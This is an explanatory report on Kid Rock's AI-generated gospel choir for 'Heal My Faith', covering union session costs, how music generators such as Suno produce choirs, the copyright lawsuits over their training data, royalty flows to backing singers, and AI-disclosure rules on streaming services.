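Published union rates show what Kid Rock would have paid to hire a choir of twelve singers for three hours in 2026 at union scale, the minimum pay under the union's agreement. SAG-AFTRA's *2021 - 2026 Sound Recordings Code Rates* sets $110 for each singer in a group of nine to sixteen, and another $81.50 for the contractor who puts the group together. The employer also pays 13.5% into health and retirement funds.

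These rates apply per hour or per side, whichever comes to more, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Sound Recordings Code* (2025). A side is one recorded track of up to four and a half minutes, and every overdub, an extra layer that the singers record over the first, is another side. There is a two-hour minimum for a group like this one. If the song is under four and a half minutes and the choir records it once and adds two overdubs, three hours and three sides come to the same amount:

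- Singers: 12 × 3 × $110 = $3,960.00
- Contractor: 3 × $81.50 = $244.50
- Health and retirement: 13.5% of $4,204.50 = $567.61
- Total: $4,772.11

The total depends heavily on how the session runs. A longer song doubles the number of sides, and a producer can hire fewer singers and have them sing every part several times.

| Choir | Singers | Contractor | Health and retirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
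| 12 singers, three layers, song under 4:30 | $3,960.00 | $244.50 | $567.61 | $4,772.11 |
| 12 singers, three layers, song between 4:31 and 9:00 | $7,920.00 | $489.00 | $1,135.22 | $9,544.22 |
| 4 singers, three layers, song under 4:30 | $1,725.00 | $210.00 | $261.23 | $2,196.23 |

With three layers, the twelve singers in the first row sound like 36 voices, and the four in the last row sound like twelve, for less than half the price. Multitrack recording let producers hire fewer singers long before AI. The union's rules allow this but require payment for each layer, so some of the saving goes back to the singers. A producer who asks Suno for a bigger choir pays no singer anything extra.

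Union scale doesn't cover the arranger, the studio or the engineer. If those cost $1,000 in total, which is a guess, the session with twelve singers comes to about $5,800. The Nashville songwriter who used Suno for demos paid $15 for a subscription. The singers and contractor alone would cost more than 300 times as much.

The time needed is harder to estimate. An arranger might spend a day on the parts and a contractor two hours on the phone. The three-hour session takes 36 hours of the twelve singers' time, for a total of about 46 hours of work. Finding an afternoon when all twelve are free might take a week. Kid Rock might have had a usable AI choir after an hour of prompting, although users who want something specific can need dozens of attempts.

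These figures support what Kid Rock told Maher about money, as Galiher reported it. If he had been trying to save money on this album, he probably would not have started with a $5,800 choir.

His explanation about time applies more to waiting than to work, because very little of those 46 hours would have been his own. He could have described what he wanted to an arranger, let the contractor make the calls, and attended the session or sent a producer. The contractor would have spared him most of the trouble for $244.50. But he could not easily have hired a choir for that same evening, so he avoided a wait of several days, which fits his description of himself as impatient.

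The money could still matter to singers even if it did not matter to him. Each of the twelve would have earned $330, plus $44.55 towards health care and retirement. Blaine's remark about his pension shows why those contributions matter too.

### Whether union rules reach this choir

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* has a section on generated vocals, but it probably does not help anyone who might have sung on "Heal My Faith". The agreement limits the terms "artist" and "singer" to humans. It defines a "Synthetic Voice" as one made with generative AI, without a recording session, that gives the clear impression of an individual artist but not of anyone identifiable.

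Kid Rock's choir meets most of this definition. AI generated it, no singers recorded it, and nobody has reported hearing a particular person in it. But the definition seems to have been written with a synthetic lead singer in mind, and the word "individual" may exclude a choir. Listeners hear a choir as a group, and a music generator can produce the whole group as one recording without making separate voices. A union lawyer could argue that a choir is many synthetic voices, and the agreement does use the plural elsewhere. A record company could answer that no single voice stands out enough to count.

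The agreement has two further conditions: US copyright law must protect the recording, and the synthetic voices must have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to artists on union terms. Kid Rock and Eminem's lead vocals should make the copyright condition easier to meet, although the choir alone may be harder to protect. Their presence does not obviously exclude the song either. The agreement calls the recordings it covers "Purely Synthetic Voice Tracks", but its definition does not rule out human singers.

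The other test raises the same question that Maher and Kid Rock disagreed about. For the section to apply, somebody would have to show that Kid Rock would otherwise have hired singers under the union agreement. It would not apply if he would have left the choir out, used a sampled one or hired singers outside the union. He is best placed to know, and he has no financial reason to say he would have hired union singers.

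Even a favourable answer would bring singers little. The agreement covers such a recording only for digital uses such as streaming, and doesn't require a session fee or anyone's permission. SAG-AFTRA says a fund run jointly with the industry distributes the digital income, so the money would presumably go to session singers in general, not to the twelve people who missed this job. If the company licensed the song for a film, it would have to report that, and the union could ask to bargain over payment, "if any". Both duties expire at the end of 31 December 2026.

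All of this binds only companies that have signed. SAG-AFTRA's *Sound Recordings* says more than 600 have, including Sony, Universal and Warner. The signatory is generally the owner of the recording, and none of the coverage of the choir says whether the owner of "Heal My Faith" has signed.

The agreement is much less strict about older studio technology. It lets companies keep using pitch correction and software that can "amplify or multiply elements of sound recordings". A producer could therefore record four gospel singers and make them sound like a crowd without the AI terms applying. Kid Rock could have done this quickly, and the four singers would have been paid.

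### Forecasts and measurements

The best-known figure on AI and musicians' income is a forecast that AI will put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It comes from a study published in December 2024 by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. The consultants who prepared the study estimated how far AI music would replace human work and how much creators would lose when companies used their work without paying. The forecast depends on those assumptions, and nobody can check it properly for at least two years.

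CISAC's forecast also concerns a different kind of income, because its member societies mainly collect royalties for people who write music, while choir singers rely on session fees. If Kid Rock wrote "Heal My Faith" and used an AI choir, he would still earn royalties as the songwriter, but no choir singers would earn session fees. The forecast could therefore overstate losses for songwriters and understate them for session singers.

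Later figures look much healthier, but they measure the industry's revenue, not musicians' work. RIAA's *Press Statements* (2026) reports that American recorded music brought in $6 billion in the first half of 2026, 6.9% more than a year earlier and ahead of inflation. Paid subscriptions accounted for $3.4 billion. The RIAA represents record companies, and its total includes money that never reaches a musician. The total shows that AI has not yet caused a collapse in spending on recorded music. Session work could still have fallen without reducing that total, because a label that stops hiring choirs has lower costs and the same sales.

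Working musicians give bleaker reports, though they do not mainly blame AI. In *The Great Purge of the American Blue Collar Musician*, Trigger (2026) argues that musicians who play clubs are giving up full-time music at an alarming pace. He blames fuel prices, flat fees for shows, cautious ticket buyers and a social media audience that prefers scandals to songs. He says the decline has "little or nothing to do with AI", though he thinks AI may still become a threat. He admits that he has no statistics for the current decline. Touring musicians are also not the group most exposed to an AI choir.

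Trigger does cite an earlier slump, in which Nashville lost 80% of its full-time songwriters between 2000 and 2010. The *Tennessean* newspaper reported that figure in 2015, using numbers from the Nashville Songwriters Association International. Trigger attributes the loss partly to streaming, but Spotify did not reach the US until 2011, so falling album sales and illegal copying were probably bigger causes. The *Tennessean* included studio musicians in what it called the collapse of the city's "musical middle class".

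That history weakens both men's arguments. Nashville's musicians have lost an enormous amount of work for reasons unrelated to AI, so a singer who is struggling in 2026 is not necessarily a victim of Suno. But the loss of 80% of the city's full-time songwriters in ten years also makes it hard to be cheerful about people finding other work, even if those who left presumably did.

None of this evidence measures AI's effect on session singers' earnings, and there appears to be no public count of their bookings for 2025 or 2026. Companies that follow the union agreement contribute to health and retirement funds for each session, and the rates differ by group size. The funds' records might therefore show whether work for groups of nine or more has fallen faster than work for soloists since music generators became good. That would be much better evidence than a forecast or people's recollections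 in twenty years.

### Whether this song cost anyone a job

Without such data, the effect of "Heal My Faith" on singers depends on what Kid Rock would have done if he couldn't generate a choir. If he would have dropped the idea, no singer lost anything. The same must be true of much of the music made with Suno, because most amateur lyricists would never have spent $4,772 on a gospel choir. Counting every AI choir on the internet as a lost session would therefore overstate how much work singers have lost.

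The argument that people who use music generators would not have hired singers anyway is weaker for Kid Rock than for hobbyists. He wanted a choir, says the price was not the obstacle, and was making an album with a room full of hired musicians. Buyers of the LM-1 drum machine were similarly professionals who already paid drummers. One established producer using a music generator may therefore take more work from singers than a hundred hobbyists would.

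If Kid Rock would otherwise have booked a choir for the same week, the AI choir directly replaced twelve people, who would have lost $330 each. The singers whom IBTimes UK described as unavailable can't have lost a booking that week, but others in Nashville may have.

Without AI, he might also have waited a few weeks for the choir to sing on the song, in which case the AI choir took a future booking from the singers. This possibility fits his own words best, because his talk of impatience makes sense only if there was something to wait for. The album's release date may have ruled out a delay, but he could have moved the date or left the song for another record.

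Some singers therefore probably lost a session to the AI choir, though nobody can name them and they may not know it themselves. The loss to each would have been small. A singer who does a hundred sessions like this a year earns $33,000, so losing one costs her 1% of her income. If thirty producers make the same choice as Kid Rock, she earns $23,100 and may have to look for another job, even though each producer cost her only $330.

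The song could still create work for singers. Kid Rock wants to perform the album at Saturday-night revivals in arenas, and a choir that toured with him would earn far more than it would have for one afternoon in a studio. He could also use a machine to fill in for people who aren't on stage, as Manilow did in 1982.

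## How a music generator makes a choir and whose singing it learned from

Two of the three largest record companies are suing Suno over how it obtained the recordings that trained its music generator, and a German court has ruled against Suno. The lawsuits depend partly on how the technology works, especially whether the generator copies old performances or makes new ones.

Suno has not published its full design. In a judgment against the company, Munich Regional Court I (2026) described versions 3.5 and 4 as a combination of a transformer, which predicts the next item in a sequence, and a diffusion model, which removes noise. Suno has since released newer versions, and nobody has reported which version Kid Rock used. Three systems with published designs can serve as examples of how the undisclosed parts might work. Meta's MusicGen dates from 2023, which is old for this field, while YuE and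 ACE-Step came out in 2025 and can generate sung lyrics.

### Turning recordings into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers called samples, each of which gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. The list is too long for a model to predict number by number, so engineers first compress it into tokens, which are short codes for small slices of sound. Jade Copet and colleagues published MusicGen's settings in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023). With those settings, 20 seconds of music shrinks as follows:

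- Samples: 20 seconds × 32,000 a second = 640,000
- Frames: 20 seconds × 50 a second = 1,000, each covering 640 samples
- Tokens: 1,000 frames × 4 codes = 4,000

Each token is the number of an entry in a list of 2,048 learned patterns. The first token in a frame gives a rough match for the sound, the second corrects the remaining error, and the other two refine the match further. Each entry number takes 11 bits, so the 20 seconds take 44,000 bits. The same passage in ordinary 16-bit audio takes about 10 million bits, more than 230 times as many.

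A matching decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Engineers train the encoder and decoder together until the output closely resembles the input, though some detail is permanently lost. According to Munich Regional Court I, Suno's tokens each cover about 10 to 50 milliseconds of sound and encode properties such as volume, timbre and whether a voice is present.

### From a prompt to many voices

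A transformer learns by predicting the next token in a recording, given the beginning of the recording and a description. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Large models have billions of parameters. Suno linked its recordings to titles, genres and lyrics from public websites, so the model could learn which sounds tend to go with which words.

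A prompt for a gospel choir works because recordings with that label often have close harmonies, handclaps and a group answering a soloist, and the prompt makes those patterns more probable. Kid Rock's phrase "Southern Gospel choir" is slightly ambiguous, because Southern gospel usually means a mostly white tradition of quartets, while the large choir many people imagine comes from black gospel. His result would have depended on how people had labelled the training recordings, and he may have needed a few attempts to get the kind of choir he meant.

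To generate music, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random, favoring the more likely ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats. MusicGen can predict four tokens per step, so 20 seconds of music takes about 1,000 steps. Its makers had removed vocals from the training data, so it was unsuitable for generating a choir that sings words.

Ruibin Yuan and colleagues solved much of that problem in *YuE* (2025). Their system turns lyrics into songs up to five minutes long. For each frame of audio, it predicts one token for the voice and another for the accompaniment, which helps keep the words clear when the band is loud. A smaller model then adds finer detail.

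ACE-Step uses diffusion. Engineers add random noise to compressed recordings and train the model to separate the noise from the music. To make a song, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt and lyrics, until it has a compressed recording that a decoder can turn into sound. It works on the whole song at once instead of from beginning to end. Junmin Gong and colleagues reported in *ACE-Step* (2025) that the model made up to four minutes of music in 20 seconds on a single high-end processor.

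In all of these methods, the model generates the choir's combined sound directly, including the small differences in pitch and timing that make it sound like a group, rather than simulating each singer. A producer who thinks one alto voice is too loud can't turn it down, because there is no individual singer or separate recording behind it. The producer can only adjust the whole choir or generate another one.

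### Fitting the choir into the song

To fit an AI choir into a finished record, the producer usually needs a stem with only the choir on it, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the generator for unaccompanied singing. If it adds a band anyway, separation software can remove most of it. Meta's Demucs, a well-known separation program, was trained on songs for which engineers had both the finished mix and the separate parts. Its standard version divides a song into drums, bass, vocals and everything else, so a lead singer and a choir end up on the same stem. Traces of cymbal or organ may remain, but on a rock record the guitars can hide them.

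The stem also has to match the song's key and tempo. If the choir came out in G at 76 beats per minute and the song is in A at 80, the producer would raise the choir by two semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, and speed it up by about 5%. Ordinary studio software can do both. Larger changes tend to make voices sound artificial, so generating a new choir is quicker.

A producer can avoid some of this by giving the generator the song to work from. Suno lets users upload a recording, and even MusicGen could follow a melody supplied as audio. Kid Rock could have generated the choir from a rough mix of "Heal My Faith", or made it separately and had an engineer fit it in. Neither he nor his engineers have described the process. The amount of human work involved may affect copyright in the finished song.

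### Why the result is usually a new performance

A music generator normally makes a new performance because it draws so many tokens at random. If a model assigns a 90% probability to the next token of a particular recording at each of 1,000 steps, its chance of reproducing all 1,000 is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in 10^46. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 37%. An exact copy is therefore likely only if the model assigns a probability of nearly 100% to each token throughout, which means it has memorised that passage.

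Exact copying is a strict test, because listeners can recognise a tune even when many tokens differ. Andrea Agostinelli and colleagues at Google measured both exact and approximate copying in *MusicLM* (2023). They gave their model up to ten seconds' worth of tokens from recordings in its training data and had it continue for five seconds. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched the original exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. Those rates are low, but 1% of the five million clips in the training data is 50,000. The test made copying easier than usual, though, because someone who types "gospel choir" does not supply the start of an existing recording.

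A model is more likely to memorise a work that appears many times in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images from the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in an image generator's training data. By a strict measure, they found 94 near-copies, mostly of pictures that had appeared at least 100 times. If music works the same way, a hit with hundreds of uploads and cover versions on YouTube is much more likely to be memorised than an obscure choir's only album.

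The most important test of Suno itself came from GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers. GEMA's staff and lawyers chose six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". For each, they gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered each song's prompt between 4 times, for "Mambo No. 5", and 176 times, for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", with 338 entries in all. For each song, GEMA submitted recordings that it said reproduced the original music.

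Suno replied that GEMA had steered its model towards the originals, since lyrics restrict the rhythm and shape of a melody. They do to a degree, but many different tunes fit the same words, and "Mambo No. 5" took only four attempts. Suno also argued that its model's parameters had too little room to store even 1% of the training data. This doesn't help Suno much, because if the training data had five million recordings, 1% would be 50,000, and GEMA needed only six.

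The judges compared the music themselves and concluded that the model had memorised the songs. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, they likened this to MP3 and JPEG files, which also preserve a work without keeping every detail. They also said that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month, so even one similar song in every 176 prompts would significantly affect the market. This last argument is weaker, because the effect depends on how many visitors type in the lyrics of famous songs. GEMA said that users commonly did so, while Suno said that this was not normal use and that it had since added filters to block copyrighted lyrics. One in 176 is also not a measured rate of copying, since GEMA said that other attempts had produced infringing music too and that it had submitted the clearest example.

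GEMA's experiment was about tunes and did not test whether Suno had reproduced anyone's voice. It also relied on lyrics from the model's training data. "Heal My Faith" has its own lyrics, so Kid Rock gave the generator no such cue, unless he asked the choir to sing lines from an old hymn. His AI choir is therefore very unlikely to reproduce a recording of one real choir, and nobody has reported a match.

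### What Suno used as training data

Whether or not Suno's output copies anyone, the company admits that it copied recordings to train its model. In its 2024 answer to the first record label lawsuit, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that were accessible on the open internet. Those files almost certainly included thousands of gospel recordings, but Suno has not published a list, so a singer cannot look up whether it used her choir's album.

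Suno gave more detail in October 2026. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks copyright cases, reports that Suno admits training on millions of recordings and downloading audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. In the German case, nobody disputed that Suno had used complete recordings, because short excerpts can't teach a model how a song develops over several minutes. For a choir, that includes how the singers hold back in the first verse and when they sing at full force.

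YouTube tries to prevent downloads with a "rolling cipher", which hides the real address of each file behind a code that changes often. Munich Regional Court I treated it as undisputed that Suno had circumvented this system. In a separate US claim, the labels accuse Suno of violating a law against bypassing technical barriers that control access to a work. Suno argues that the cipher controls only copying, because anyone can watch the videos for free. Suno could lose on this claim even if its training is found to be fair use.

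### The American lawsuits and Warner's settlement

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license music to Suno. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026.

Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno and filed another on 18 September 2026. The judge had said the extra works belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The original suit covers 560 recordings and the new one 60,202. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 60,202 recordings counted separately, the total could range from about $45 million to $9 billion. The higher figure is well above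 the $5.4 billion valuation Suno celebrated in June.

*Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels also argue Suno trained its version 6 models indirectly on unlicensed music. In general, a new model can benefit from old training data without using the original recordings again, for example by learning from songs that an older model made. So even if the new training is licensed, some of the model's abilities may still come from unlicensed music.

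The country singer Tony Justice also filed a proposed class action against Suno in June 2025, on behalf of independent artists whose recordings it had allegedly copied. Singers hired for someone else's session would have trouble joining such a case because they usually don't own the recordings.

A fair use ruling in the main American case is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The judge set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions that could settle that question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). On 30 October, the day Kid Rock told Maher about his choir, Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until the judge decides on fair use in the first.

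Eminem records for a label that Universal owns. If Kid Rock made the choir on "Heal My Faith" with Suno, as seems likely, a Universal artist is rapping on a song made with a product that Universal says was built on stolen recordings.

### The arguments over fair use

American judges consider four factors when deciding whether copying was fair use: its purpose, the nature of the copied work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. When judging purpose, they ask whether the copying was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose or produced something with a different character.

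Suno says its copying was part of a technical process that the public never sees and that led to a new product. In Munich it argued that it had extracted only information about style and structure, which nobody owns. American law gives this argument some support, because copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, and anyone may record an imitation. Kid Rock could have hired twelve people to sound exactly like a famous choir without infringing the copyright in that choir's records. An AI choir that merely sounds similar is hard to challenge under that copyright, so the labels concentrate on the copies Suno made for training.

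The nature of the works and the amount taken favour the labels, because Suno copied complete recordings of highly creative work. The labels also rely on the theory of market dilution, which holds that AI songs can harm the market for existing music by flooding it with competitors, even if no song is a copy. Warner's deal may also help Universal and Sony, since it shows that some music companies are willing to sell licences for training. Suno accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

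Market dilution resembles Maher's complaint, but it protects the owners of copyrighted recordings. The judge must decide whether AI music reduces the value of those recordings. A singer who loses a booking has lost a day's work, not a copyrighted recording, so the labels could win on market dilution without any court considering the harm to her.

No American court has yet decided whether training a music generator is fair use, and related cases have had mixed results. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta's use of books to train their language models was fair use. Neither case involved proof that the models' outputs closely copied the books. The judge in Anthropic's case did not excuse the way it had obtained some of the books, so the company later paid at least $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. That could be a bad sign for Suno, given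 how it obtained its audio.

In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected a fair use defence in a case about an AI legal search tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Music industry groups had supported the winning side. But the tool competed with the legal database its developer had copied, and it did not generate new works the way Suno does. The ruling also does not bind the court in Massachusetts.

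The German court went further than any American one. It applied US law to Suno's training in the US and found that all four fair use factors weighed against the company, according to the German law firm SKW Schwarz. It treated the two California cases as different because Suno's outputs closely resembled the originals. The judgment of 31 July 2026 prohibits Suno from training on the six songs, storing them in a model in Germany or distributing its versions of them, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000.

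The judges wrote that "not all models memorize their training data" and limited their finding on fair use to this case. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* makes a broader claim, presenting the decision as proof that AI companies need a licence for its members' music. Suno says the judges misunderstood both its technology and US law, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*. The judgment was open to appeal, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that it has no direct legal effect on the American cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London took a different view of the technology, finding that an image generator did not store copies of its training pictures.

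The German reasoning depends on recognisable copies, so GEMA's evidence has little bearing on Kid Rock's choir if the choir resembles no existing song. The American labels object to the training itself, whatever the generator produces, so their case matters more to background singers.

### Whether the money reaches choir singers

Singers may not be paid when a recording they sang on is licensed. Suno needs permission from whoever owns the recording and whoever owns the song, usually a label and a publisher. Session singers typically take a fee and own neither. When Warner announced its deal, it said artists and songwriters could choose whether to let Suno's users use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new music. That choice is valuable to a star with a recognisable voice, but few users would ask for an individual choir singer.

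The American Federation of Musicians, a union with 70,000 members in the US and Canada, is suing Universal and two Warner labels. It says they licensed their catalogues to Suno and another music generator, Udio, without notifying or paying session musicians. The union's agreement with the labels requires payment when they put an old recording to a "new use", and the union argues that AI training is one. According to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026), the labels replied in August that the agreement sets no rate for AI, so the two sides should bargain over it instead of going to court. Mixmag also reported on the attempt to have the case dismissed, in *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

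The union points out that the labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024, arguing that AI harmed human creators, and then claimed that they owed session musicians nothing from the licences. The labels may still be right about the contract, but the union's criticism of how they presented their lawsuits is fair. If the case goes ahead, the labels might have to disclose their AI deals and which recordings they handed over. Session players could then find out whether a generator had been trained on their work.

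AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), the website of a campaign the union launched in October, demands consent, credit and compensation whenever musicians' work is used for AI. The union was due to resume talks with the major labels on 3 November. *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) quotes the composer Will Wells, a union member: "We don't want to stop the advancement of technology."

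Even if the union wins, the money may not reach choirs, because its agreement with the labels mainly covers instrumentalists and others such as arrangers. SAG-AFTRA represents the singers. The payments it won for synthetic vocals depend on what a label releases, so they do not compensate a singer for Suno's training on her recording. SAG-AFTRA can ask each label to meet twice a year to discuss the label's plans for generative AI, and those meetings would be a good opportunity to raise payment for training.

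There is already a way to pay unnamed singers for the use of old recordings. When an American internet radio station plays music under the standard licence set by law, half the royalties go to the owner of the recording and 45% to the featured artists. The remaining 5% goes through a fund and is split equally between backing musicians and backing singers. The labels' private deals with AI companies could use the same split, but they don't have to.

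Payments for training would probably bring a choir little money. Suppose, using invented figures, that Suno paid $100 million a year, divided equally among ten million recordings. Each recording would earn $10, of which the backing singers would receive 25 cents. In a choir of twelve, each singer would get about two cents, compared with $330 for a three-hour session at union scale. Even a payment a hundred times larger would give each singer only about $2. Singers on many recordings would get more, but payments for training are still unlikely to make up for much lost work.

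A music generator can also be trained on music that people supplied for the purpose. In July 2026 GEMA launched a dataset of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, licensed for both the songs and the recordings. Training on such a dataset would address much of the complaint about permission, but the singers might still receive nothing. GEMA represents writers and publishers, so whether a singer gets paid depends on her agreement with the owner of the recording.

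### Where the drum machine comparison breaks down

Kid Rock's comparison with the drum machine holds for the person making the record, who either way gets a part without hiring a musician to play or sing it. Both machines also get their sound from human performances, and neither normally plays back a complete earlier performance.

The comparison with the LM-1 drum machine fails because the LM-1 used single hits, while a music generator learns from whole performances. The generator therefore also picks up the phrasing and harmony that singers spend years learning and that make one gospel choir better than another.

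Kid Rock's comparison also fails on permission. Roger Linn got the LM-1's drum sounds from a friend, but Suno downloaded millions of recordings without asking the performers, and probably nobody could say which of them shaped a particular AI choir. The comparison would be much closer if Linn had built his machine by copying every drum recording he could find.

Clyde Stubblefield played the drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", which hip-hop producers sampled on hundreds of records. American courts eventually made it risky to use such samples without a licence, but the fees went to the owners of the recording and the song, and Stubblefield owned neither. If Universal and Sony defeat Suno, any licence fees for their gospel records could likewise go to the owners and not the singers.

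## Whether listeners must be told and who owns the result

Kid Rock probably had no legal duty to tell listeners that AI made the choir on "Heal My Faith". Some streaming services require more than the law does, but most of their rules target songs made entirely by AI, and this one has two human stars and an AI choir. Ownership is clearer because US copyright protects the parts of a recording that people created, even if AI generated other parts.

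### What the streaming services require

Spotify leaves disclosure to the artist. Its AI Credits, notes in a song's credits on how the artist used AI, can cover lyrics, vocals, instrumentals or production separately, according to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*. Kid Rock could therefore disclose that AI made only the choir. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* reports that Spotify began testing these credits in April 2026 and shows them only when an artist has chosen to disclose through a label or distributor. Spotify supports a common format for this information from DDEX, which sets data standards for the music industry, but the format doesn't require labels to send it.

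Many artists do volunteer it. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day.

Spotify's better-known "AI Persona" badge marks artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, so it doesn't apply to Kid Rock. Mixdown's *Spotify rolls out an AI Persona badge for AI-generated artists* notes that someone who uses AI in the studio and releases music under their own name won't get one. Spotify had begun rolling out the badge by 20 October, three days after his album came out, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). Kid Rock could qualify for a different badge, "Verified by Spotify", which confirms that an artist is a real person, but a fan could easily take it to mean that the singing is human too.

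Apple Music has the strictest wording. In March 2026 it introduced voluntary AI tags, which could cover elements that AI had made in whole or in part, according to Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content*. In August, Apple emailed labels and distributors to say that they would have to tag anything in which AI had created "a material portion". The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* reports that Apple did not define "material", name a penalty or say when the requirement would start. Complete Music Update (2026) quotes a gentler line from the same email: "we ask that they tag it as such".

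A gospel choir seems like a material portion of a song about faith, so Kid Rock's distributor would be safest tagging it. But Apple plans only one visible label, "Made With AI", so "Heal My Faith" would get the same label as a song generated from a single prompt. This gives a distributor a reason to decide that the choir isn't material.

Deezer has tagged AI music with its own detector since June 2025, without relying on uploaders to disclose it. The detector looks for fully generated tracks, and Deezer received almost 90,000 of these a day in June 2026. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic content. Its guidance has listed synthetically generated music as an example, without setting a minimum for how much of the song must be synthetic.

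| Service | Who supplies the information | Must "Heal My Faith" have a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Artist, through a label or distributor | No |
| Apple Music | Label or distributor | Probably, if the choir is "material" |
| Deezer | Deezer's detector | No, because people sing the lead |
| YouTube | Uploader | Possibly |

The record industry has proposed a common system with two labels, supported by the American record companies' association, the Grammys and SAG-AFTRA. *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), from IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, defines the labels. A track is "AI-Generated" if AI performed the lead vocal or a key instrumental part. It is "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments but AI made some other expressive elements.

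"Heal My Faith" fits the second description well, except possibly in the refrain. If the choir sings the refrain alone, someone could argue that AI performed one of the lead vocals.

The scheme is voluntary, and even a label that follows it wouldn't tell fans much. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the suggested icons, an upper-case "AI" for generated tracks and a lower-case "ai" for assisted ones. Many listeners would miss the difference on a phone, and those who noticed it still wouldn't know whether AI had made the choir or only a tambourine part. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that a choice between "AI" and "Not AI" is too crude for something as layered as music. It considers a description of what AI did more useful, and Spotify's credits come closest to providing one.

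The industry's labels also do not cover songwriting. The Hypebot guest essay *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises this gap. A singer could hire a human choir to perform lyrics written entirely by a chatbot and need no label. Kid Rock says Suno did not write his songs, but he would need a label for his backing vocals.

### The missing answer about the credits

Nobody covering "Heal My Faith" has reported whether the song or the album has an AI credit. Reporters have quoted interviews and a television appearance, not the credits on a streaming service or in the CD booklet, so it is unclear whether Kid Rock disclosed the choir's origin there.

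Kid Rock wrote a foreword for the album. In the lines Galiher quotes, he says he is proud of the guests and hopes his friendship with Eminem will set an example for people who have stopped speaking over politics. Those lines don't mention AI, but they are only an excerpt.

If there is no credit, Kid Rock's *Billboard* interview before release still counts in his favour. But it is a poor substitute for a credit that stays with the recording, because someone who hears the song on a playlist in two years is unlikely to look up an old interview.

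### What the law requires

No US federal law generally requires artists to label AI vocals. California's AI Transparency Act, set to take effect in August 2026, covers audio, but it requires companies that run large AI systems to embed a hidden mark in what their systems produce. The Next Web reported that Suno added watermarks and fingerprints to its output that same month, but Kid Rock may have made his choir earlier or with another product. Even if the choir had a watermark, changing its pitch and mixing it under guitars could make the mark hard to recover.

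The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but the act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and falsely appears authentic. An invented choir that doesn't sound like any existing choir probably falls outside that definition. The act allows lighter disclosure for artistic works so that a notice doesn't spoil them.

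Falsely crediting the choir would be riskier than saying nothing about how it was made. When the public learned in 1990 that the pop duo Milli Vanilli were credited with other people's singing on their own album, the Recording Academy took back their Grammy and record buyers sued. There are no reports that Kid Rock credited his choir to real singers or to an invented group.

### Whether anyone could tell by listening

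The best-known listening test suggests that most people can't recognise AI music. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer, which published the results in November. Participants heard three tracks, two fully generated by AI and one made by people, and Deezer reported that 97% couldn't tell which were which.

Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three tracks would get them all right 12.5% of the time, so a success rate of 3% is worse than guessing. Most likely, either the AI tracks were convincing enough to push people towards the same wrong answer, or many people were unsure and didn't guess. Either way, the test shows that these three tracks fooled people, not that 97% of the public can never hear the difference. Deezer, which has built its own detector, also benefits from the impression that listeners can't reliably identify AI music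 by ear.

Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2025, using songs that ordinary users had made with Suno. Listeners heard pairs of songs and tried to pick the AI one. They did little better than chance when the songs were unrelated, but chose correctly about two-thirds of the time when the songs were similar. They often mentioned the vocals when explaining their choices.

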